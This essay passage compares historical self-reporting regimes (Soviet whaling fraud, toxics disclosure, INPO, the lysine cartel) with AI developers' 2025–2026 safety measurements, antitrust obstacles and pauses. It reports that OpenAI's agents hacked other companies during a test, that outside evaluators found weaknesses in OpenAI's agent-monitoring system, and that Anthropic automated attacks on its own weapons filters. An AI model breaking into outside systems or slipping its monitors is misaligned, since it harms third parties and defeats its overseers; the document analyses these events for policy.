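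Delegates kept quiet partly because the convention let countries report only their own violations. In 1960, whalers in Norway openly discussed Soviet cheating, but Norway did not raise it at the IWC because it feared the Soviet Union would leave and the agreement would collapse. AI developers could be similarly reluctant to expose a rival's violations if a limit depended on every large company taking part.

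The truth came out by chance after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 the South African biologist Peter Best complained that he had too few records of right whale fetuses to publish a paper. A colleague mentioned this to the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov, who offered data on several hundred. Killing right whales had been banned since 1935, so the data showed that Soviet whalers had broken the ban. Yablokov made the fraud public in a speech in Texas in December 1993.

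Investigators could reconstruct the catches because the fleets had kept a secret second log of the true figures. An AI developer that published a false measurement would probably have a similar record, since its researchers need accurate numbers to do their work. An employee or an embedded evaluator could find it, perhaps in days. The whale biologist Yuri Mikhalev knew what was happening in the 1960s, but when he and some colleagues complained, the authorities stopped his pay for eight months.

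### What the observers changed

Norway first proposed independent observers on whaling ships in 1954, but the scheme didn't begin until 1972, largely because of the Soviet Union. It demanded that countries first settle their shares of the catch, and at one point insisted that observers on its ships come only from communist countries.

The Soviet Union's large-scale illegal whaling stopped once the observers arrived. The observers also seem to have exposed cheating by Japan. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) examined the lengths of female sperm whales that Japanese fleets reported from the Southern Hemisphere. Between 1960 and 1971, 98.1% were at or above the legal minimum of 11.6 metres, compared with 2.8% in the secret records of a Soviet fleet that hunted at similar latitudes. From 1972, with observers on board, the Japanese share dropped to 9.1%.

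The IWC lowered the minimum length in the same year, so some of the drop may have come from crews who could now legally take smaller whales. But the lower minimum can't explain the earlier figures. Almost nine in ten of the Japanese females supposedly measured between 11.6 and 12.0 metres, just long enough to be legal. Ivashchenko and Clapham found much the same in the North Pacific (*What's the catch?*, 2015). In one area where Japanese and Soviet fleets both worked in the summer of 1969, 98.5% of the females in the Japanese reports were of legal size, compared with 3.7% in the secret Soviet records.

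This kind of bunching is a useful warning sign because outsiders can see it from the published figures alone. If AI developers agreed not to go below a loss of 0.70 and several then reported models at 0.701, auditors should look at those models first.

The observer scheme was seriously flawed because Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's ships while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, by Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues, discusses evidence that some illegal whaling and false reporting continued for years after 1972 with the inspectors' complicity. Other observers missed violations because one person could not watch the deck day and night. Soviet crews illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. They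 needed to distract the observer for only about half an hour while they cut up a whale.

The observers were much better than self-reporting, but their value depended on how independent and how numerous they were. Rival AI companies that inspected each other might be just as lenient, particularly if they all disliked the limit.

### Limits and the incentive to lie

The High Plains needed a limit on use, but limits did not save the cod or the whales. Canadian ministers based cod quotas on a bad estimate and then overrode the advice they were given. Whaling limits gave whalers a reason to lie about their catches, since a country that could legally kill any whale would have had no illegal catch to hide.

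AI developers are now in roughly the position of the irrigators outside Sheridan 6 before 2018. They publish some figures, and no rule requires them to halt a training run or do anything else if the figures are bad. A company may already want to impress investors or play down a risk, but it would have a stronger incentive to game the measure under Pachocki's common limits, because a bad figure could stop it from training its next model. The honesty of the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published so far is therefore weak evidence of how honestly companies would report under such limits.

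The incentive to deceive can also weaken. Lars Walløe, a whale scientist at the University of Oslo, told the journal Science that whalers have less reason to do so now that they hunt for meat instead of oil.

Sheridan 6 is encouraging because its data come from the farmers' own annual reports, even though the limit gives them a reason to understate their pumping. Meters on every well and the state's separate measurements of the water table help keep the farmers honest. If they had secretly kept pumping as before, the aquifer would have kept falling at the old rate, but its decline slowed by two thirds. A limit on AI training would need a similar cross-check. Records of computing power use could provide one, because a company that claimed to have stopped training would have trouble explaining why its chips were still busy.

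### The trouble with famous failures

The High Plains, the northern cod and Soviet whaling are well known because they went badly. A fishery whose managers read the data and cut the quota in time attracts much less attention, so these cases can't show how often shared data fail to prevent overuse. Most of the communities with monitors in the review by Cox and colleagues succeeded, though they were much smaller than an ocean fishery.

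In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman looked at 20 cod stocks and found that fishing had been very heavy in the years before they collapsed. This makes it more likely that overfishing destroyed the northern cod too. But these stocks were in decline, so neither they nor further examples of failure can show us much about how often good data and sensible quotas keep a stock healthy.

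Even so, the High Plains show that accurate public data are not always enough to stop overuse. The comparisons within the cases are also more informative than the cases themselves, because they don't depend on how many other fisheries or aquifers did well. Sheridan 6 and its neighbours had the same data but different limits, and the Japanese fleets reported very different catches before and after observers came aboard.

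Sheridan 6 faces the opposite objection, that people may have heard of it because it succeeded. Kansas now has four other areas with similar agreements, which will be a fairer test. Golden's early results from one of them, in Wichita County, show no loss of farm income.

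## Competing firms that report on themselves

Companies that make similar products compete for customers, unlike farmers who share an aquifer. American factories, chemical companies, nuclear operators and the members of a price-fixing cartel have still reported on themselves, with very different results.

### Factories that published their pollution

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories with at least ten full-time employees must report each year how much of a listed chemical they release into the air, water and land if they use more than a set amount of it. The list began with about 300 chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for every factory by name. It can fine a company that fails to report, but the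 inventory itself sets no limit on releases.

Some managers had never seen totals for their own companies' toxic releases. In 1988, before the first national figures came out, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. Nationally, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the reporting list fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999.

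Investors reacted too. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that 436 listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the EPA published the first figures, after adjusting for wider market movements. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries, though this may be partly because they had more pollution to cut.

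Much of what companies did in response was less useful than the totals suggest. *Toxics Release Information* (Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova, 1998) examined chemical companies whose share prices fell after repeated disclosures. These companies released less on their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, and the amount of waste they generated hardly changed. Ugandan villagers similarly moved their tree-cutting away from the monitored paths.

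The reports are also partly guesswork, because the law lets factories estimate their releases instead of measuring them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that factories reported. It also examined the first digits of the reported numbers, which in honest data of this kind tend to follow a known pattern, with 1 the most common. The reports for lead and nitric acid departed from that pattern, which suggests that some factories were not reporting accurately. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts could be due to factories that used slightly less of a chemical, fell below the reporting threshold and dropped out of the data.

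The remaining decline was probably real, but it is hard to attribute to reporting because Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990, and every large factory had to report, which left no comparison group. Drinking water provides a better test. From the late 1990s, larger American water suppliers had to mail their customers an annual report on water quality, including any violations. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that this requirement cut violations by 30% to 44%. The suppliers had always tested their water and been subject to legal limits. The only change was who saw the results, so this is good evidence that publicity can make companies keep to an existing limit.

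AI developers would feel similar pressure over figures that are plainly bad news, such as the number of harmful actions their agents took undetected, but not over a loss curve that pleases investors.

### A voluntary programme without penalties

The American chemical industry also responded to Bhopal with a programme of its own. In 1988 its trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, whose principles and codes covered more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to talking to neighbours. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, which did not publish individual companies' results. The association could in theory expel a member that ignored the codes, but had not done so by the time King and Lenox (2000) evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

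King and Lenox could check on members because the Toxics Release Inventory covered both members and non-members. They used data on about 3,600 factories owned by some 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how much a factory of a given size and industry would normally release. A factory's score was the difference between that amount and what it reported, so a company could not improve its scores merely by shrinking.

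Members polluted more than comparable companies before they joined. Afterwards, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required, and that an industry will struggle to regulate itself without explicit penalties.

Companies that joined may already have had problems that were harder to fix. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this and got an even worse result, with members' factories releasing about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution between 1988 and 2001 than equivalent factories outside the programme. However, their companion study of industrial accidents estimated that membership cut accidents by about two thirds.

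An explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Members apparently acted on the part of the programme that protected them. This suggests that voluntary self-measurement by AI developers would do more to stop their agents from deleting company files than to stop their models from helping a stranger make a weapon.

The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s. The auditors check that a company has a sound system for managing its risks, but they don't check how much it pollutes. The few studies of the period since then have not settled whether certification reduced emissions.

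The accuracy of an audit may depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent checks put the share at 59%. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the old system to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. An AI developer that selects its own embedded evaluators and controls what they publish is uncomfortably close to Gujarat's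 old system, however honest the evaluators are.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American company that ran a reactor. By the end of the year, those companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere could shut them all down. They also had a financial stake in each other's safety, because federal law requires the owners of all the other reactors to help pay if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

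About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch people work as well as reading the plant's records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It gives the operator a detailed report, which it keeps from the public so that plant staff will speak freely about mistakes.

The ratings reach people who can act on them. INPO briefs the operator's chief executive in person, and at an annual meeting the industry's chief executives see how each other's plants have done. An executive whose plant ranks near the bottom in front of the peers whose opinion he values most has a strong reason to fix it. A mutual insurer owned by the operators also uses the ratings to set premiums, so a bad rating costs the operator money.

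The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then told the company's directors bluntly that its managers were to blame, and the chairman and the president soon left. The shutdown let INPO force a change that its own warnings had not produced. Operators who ignore INPO's private criticism know that the NRC may act against them next. The NRC can look at INPO's reports, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that it need not release such reports to the public.

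Emergency shutdowns fell from more than seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, which leaves no comparison group. Both INPO and the NRC also failed to catch serious corrosion in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

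The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is an attractive model for AI because it lets companies learn from each other's failures without publishing anything that would help an attacker. But when INPO was founded in 1979, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a safer plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Pennsylvania. AI developers would be sending their engineers into a direct competitor's laboratories. They also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and no law makes them pay for each other's accidents. Such a law could give developers a financial reason to care about a rival's safety.

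### How the lysine cartel kept its members honest

Cartels are the clearest example of competitors using shared measurements to restrain themselves. Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American food processor, began selling lysine, an animal feed additive, in 1991, and prices dropped sharply. ADM then conspired with four Asian producers to raise prices. The conspiracy is unusually well documented because an ADM executive secretly recorded meetings for the FBI.

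In 1992 the producers agreed on higher prices, but not on how much each would sell. Prices rose, then fell back in 1993 as each suspected the others of selling too much. That autumn they agreed on a tonnage for each company, and prices recovered. The deal lasted until the FBI raided ADM in June 1995. ADM later paid a $100 million fine, which also covered its part in a citric acid cartel.

Every month, each producer in the lysine cartel reported its sales to an executive at Ajinomoto, a Japanese member, who compiled the figures for the group. The cartel provided for audits, and ADM had shown Ajinomoto's staff around its factory in Illinois to prove how much it could make. A producer that sold more than its share over the year had to compensate those that had sold less by buying lysine from them.

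Suppose, with invented numbers, that lysine costs $1,500 a tonne to make and sells for $2,500. One company exceeds its quota by 2,000 tonnes and makes an extra $2 million. It must then buy 2,000 tonnes at $2,500 a tonne from a company that fell short. Buying them costs $1,000 a tonne more than making them, so the company loses the $2 million it gained. The cartel could correct a small excess without proving bad faith or starting a price war, much as Ostrom's villages charged small fines instead of expelling people.

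This gives the company an obvious reason to under-report its sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, explain why it might tell the truth anyway. In their model nobody can see another company's prices or sales, and the cartel is more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low, because low totals suggest that someone is cheating. A company that hides a tonne therefore saves the payment on it but puts its future cartel profits at slightly greater risk. It does best to be honest if

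$$\phi V \geq z$$

where z is the payment on each excess tonne, φ is how much one hidden tonne raises the chance of collapse, and V is what the company would lose if the cartel collapsed. With a payment of $1,000 a tonne and $50 million at stake, honesty pays if each hidden tonne raises the chance of collapse by at least one in 50,000. As in the repeated game described earlier, companies comply because they value the future of the agreement. The cost is that demand sometimes falls for innocent reasons, so the cartel must occasionally break down when nobody has cheated.

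Developers could copy the graded penalty. For example, a developer that trained past a shared limit might have to delay its next model by twice the time it had gained. Giving developers a reason to report honestly is harder. They have no figure like the market total for lysine with which to detect secret training, except perhaps the number of advanced chips in use, and a developer that expected to win the race outright would care little about the agreement's future.

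Restraint was also easier for the cartel because its members earned more by selling less, at their customers' expense. Slowing down might save AI developers some money on computing power, but it would also delay their revenue and let outsiders catch up. The historical record also overrepresents cartels that worked, since investigators are unlikely to discover one that collapsed within weeks.

### Who sees the figures and what happens next

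| | Who saw a company's figures | Who checked them | What followed a bad figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Everyone | The EPA, lightly, and outside researchers | Bad publicity, a lower share price |
| Responsible Care before certification | The trade association | Nobody outside the company | Very little |
| INPO | The operator, other chief executives, the insurer and, on request, the regulator | Visiting inspectors, including engineers from other plants | Embarrassment among peers, higher premiums, possible action by the regulator |
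| Lysine cartel | The other members | Other members and auditors | Compulsory purchases from rivals, possible collapse of the cartel |

INPO and the cartel kept their figures from the public and still changed what companies did, so secrecy doesn't explain the differences. Responsible Care was the only arrangement under which a company could report bad results, or false ones, with almost no consequences. Companies that published their pollution figures faced some pressure but found easy ways to relieve it.

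Four cases are too few to show how much each feature contributed. INPO's members also all feared closure, and the cartel's members shared a profit. But Responsible Care is the closest of the four to what AI developers can set up by themselves, and it has the worst record. The INPO and cartel arrangements depend on competitors seeing each other's private figures and acting on them together, which is the conduct competition authorities watch most closely.

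### What competition law allows AI developers to do

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could treat a joint pause as illegal per se because it is, in form, a promise by rivals to stop developing and releasing products.

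He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that resembles Pachocki's common limits. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, fall in between, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for leaving, would also prove an agreement in court.

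Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of an engineering association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices led to dangerous work. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

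European law takes a similar position, though its rules differ. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements that limit or control "technical development". Companies can defend such an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers would be agreeing to be safer, not less safe as the carmakers had, but they would still be limiting how far a technology advances. The Commission also told the carmakers which technical cooperation was acceptable, such as a standard shape for the filler pipe, so shared standards for testing AI models should carry much less legal risk than a shared limit.

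Whether companies can legally share information depends on what they share and why. The table roughly summarizes the law as of late 2026, which no court has yet tested in a case about AI.

| What developers do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Each publishes its own results and decides alone what to do | Low risk | Low risk, unless the announcements serve to coordinate |
| They share test methods or details of an accident | Usually judged by the rule of reason | Usually lawful if it reveals no commercial plans |
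| They privately exchange results for unreleased models or training schedules | Serious risk, especially without safeguards | Serious risk, because it reveals future strategy |
| They agree to stop at a common limit | May be illegal per se | Probably unlawful unless they can prove the defence |
| They obey a law that orders them to stop | Little or no risk | Little or no risk if the law leaves them no choice |

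Uncertainty about competition law may already affect what developers measure together. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, but only those already released. In comments to regulators, the International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument in the legal publication Lawfare that competition law may have kept unreleased models out of such tests. The companies had other reasons to protect unreleased models, which matter most for pacing, so the law was probably not the only obstacle to testing them.

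American officials have done little to remove the doubt. At the end of its term, the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) report that the two agencies asked for views on possible new guidance in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Justice Department's acting head of competition enforcement warned AI companies about unlawful collaboration and information-sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

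### The lawsuit and the search for an exemption

On September 12, 2026, in his essay on pacing, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between developers or at least issue a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption. On September 18, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that a slower pace would give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

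The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. Public agreement with a general idea is fairly weak evidence of a binding deal. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own.

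Even a weak antitrust case could discourage the conditional promises that an assurance game requires. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which a lawyer could read as an invitation to coordinate. A company takes the least legal risk by promising restraint whatever its rivals do, but that promise would also put it at the greatest disadvantage if they race.

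Officials in Washington responded coldly to Amodei's request. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, since the regulations could keep out new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal view. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators as an attempt to shield their businesses from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's competition chief had argued a month earlier that competition between AI companies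 reduces risk. An American official at the time was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

Narrower proposals have come before Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a limited exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but the plaintiffs wrote in September that Congress had still enacted none. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a separate bill to protect joint work on AI security risks. Legal protection for sharing information about a security flaw might not cover an agreement to stop training.

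Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A favourable letter would reassure developers about the Justice Department, but it would not stop customers or state governments from suing.

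Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop when their models pass set capability thresholds, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Such a statute would also give developers a regulator to back their figures, as the NRC backs INPO's. In June 2026, he saw no sign that such a statute was coming.

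## How AI developers have acted on published measurements

Frontier developers have tested their models for dangerous capabilities for several years, and since 2023 some have promised to act on the results. Companies have then held back in only a few cases, mostly in 2026, and usually in response to something they had learned about their own models. There is much less evidence that any company held back because it or a rival had published a measurement.

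### Safety frameworks and their exceptions for rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks. Because the frameworks specify safeguards for each level of capability, a developer that builds the safeguards in time does not have to slow down.

The frameworks also account for rivals that do not take similar precautions. OpenAI's April 2025 version says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

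In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training stronger models if its safeguards were not ready. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy kept a narrower promise to delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

These exceptions make sense in an assurance game, but they can make a shared measurement a reason to weaken safeguards. If one company's published results show that its model has passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, the others may lower their own. In contrast, Anthropic has said it expects to slow down if its leading rivals verifiably do so, which means that evidence of their restraint could lead to more restraint.

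### Cross-testing and Mythos Preview

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

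In the exercise, two rival companies exchanged unflattering measurements, but neither announced any restraint as a result. The exercise was very unlikely to lead to restraint, because the models were already on sale and neither company had agreed to act if its model scored badly.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a much better example of a measurement leading to restraint. Tests showed the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain or defend important software, so they could fix the flaws first.

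Anthropic said its safety framework had not required this decision, so the restraint did not come from a limit set in advance. It did not come from a rival's figures either. The limited release also brought the company a lot of publicity and saved computing power, but the danger was real enough to explain the decision without either motive. The restraint covered only outside access, and Anthropic kept using the model internally and developing stronger ones.

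### OpenAI's pause

Pressure on developers rose sharply in July 2026, when employees of the leading companies published their petition for a slower pace and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies during a test. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to improve its safety and security, a step it said hurt its competitive position, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

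OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, described both the breach and preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, which OpenAI had never assigned to a model before. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and devise attacks on those systems largely on its own.

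OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards for Astra's release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself after Astra neared the threshold.

Rules written in advance are supposed to hold when a developer is tempted to relax them for a new model, so the timing of the rewrite is a little uncomfortable. The new rules may well be stricter, but a company can still change limits it sets for itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

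The breach probably did more than the measurement to bring about the pause. Basu notes a September 29 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some people at OpenAI were worried well before the breach, but their warnings did not stop the work.

The pause also had no obvious effect on the year's progress. Cotra and Denain fitted their steep line to OpenAI's releases from February 2026 onwards, a period that includes the pause.

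### Promises without penalties

Amodei gave two reasons for his September call to slow down. One was an incident, and the other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He had also changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023, he wrote, nobody could have said what to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

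The essay committed Anthropic to working with embedded evaluators without waiting for rivals, but not to slowing down alone. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

The White House accord followed on September 29, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others train on. The one-page document calls for four layers of checks at companies, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves no obvious way to penalise a company that ignores it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. On the same day, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

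The accord resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme before that programme had auditors, except that the accord asks for outside evaluators. METR says it had already piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so the idea was not new to most of the signatories.

Outside evaluators can find things that companies miss. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses in the version in use up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The repairs that followed from this measurement are useful, but they are not an example of restraint.

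Anthropic's self-set safety goals have worked in a similar way. A company can easily agree to be measured on work it wants to do anyway, and Anthropic promised to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

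### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's self-measurement. Anthropic publishes risk reports that discuss, among other things, whether AI is speeding up its research dangerously. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably.

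The August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

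METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic more likely stated an uncertain estimate too confidently than adjusted it to stay within the threshold, though any figure just inside a limit deserves suspicion. Readers know about the discrepancy only because an outsider saw both the estimate and the published statement.

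METR's main assessment, published on November 5, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

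The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's capability index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

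ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the result with Amodei's appeal for a slower pace. The contrast is awkward for him but does not show that he was insincere, because the measured period began in October 2025 and METR finished its work inside the company less than seven weeks after he published his essay. Only a second assessment could show whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

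METR had also planned a more direct test of restraint, which was to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capability and improving safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic had published its own figures on its use of computing power in September, but without the check, outsiders still have to take its word for them.

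METR's independence was also limited. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, and it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. It was more independent than the Gujarat auditors whom factories hired and paid, but it still worked inside Anthropic on Anthropic's terms.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage in which he wrote that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI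 guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

Along with the delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

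The AI Futures Project estimated how much each of these waits would slow the arrival of more dangerous AI. The figures come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and are medians of wide ranges:

| Step | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
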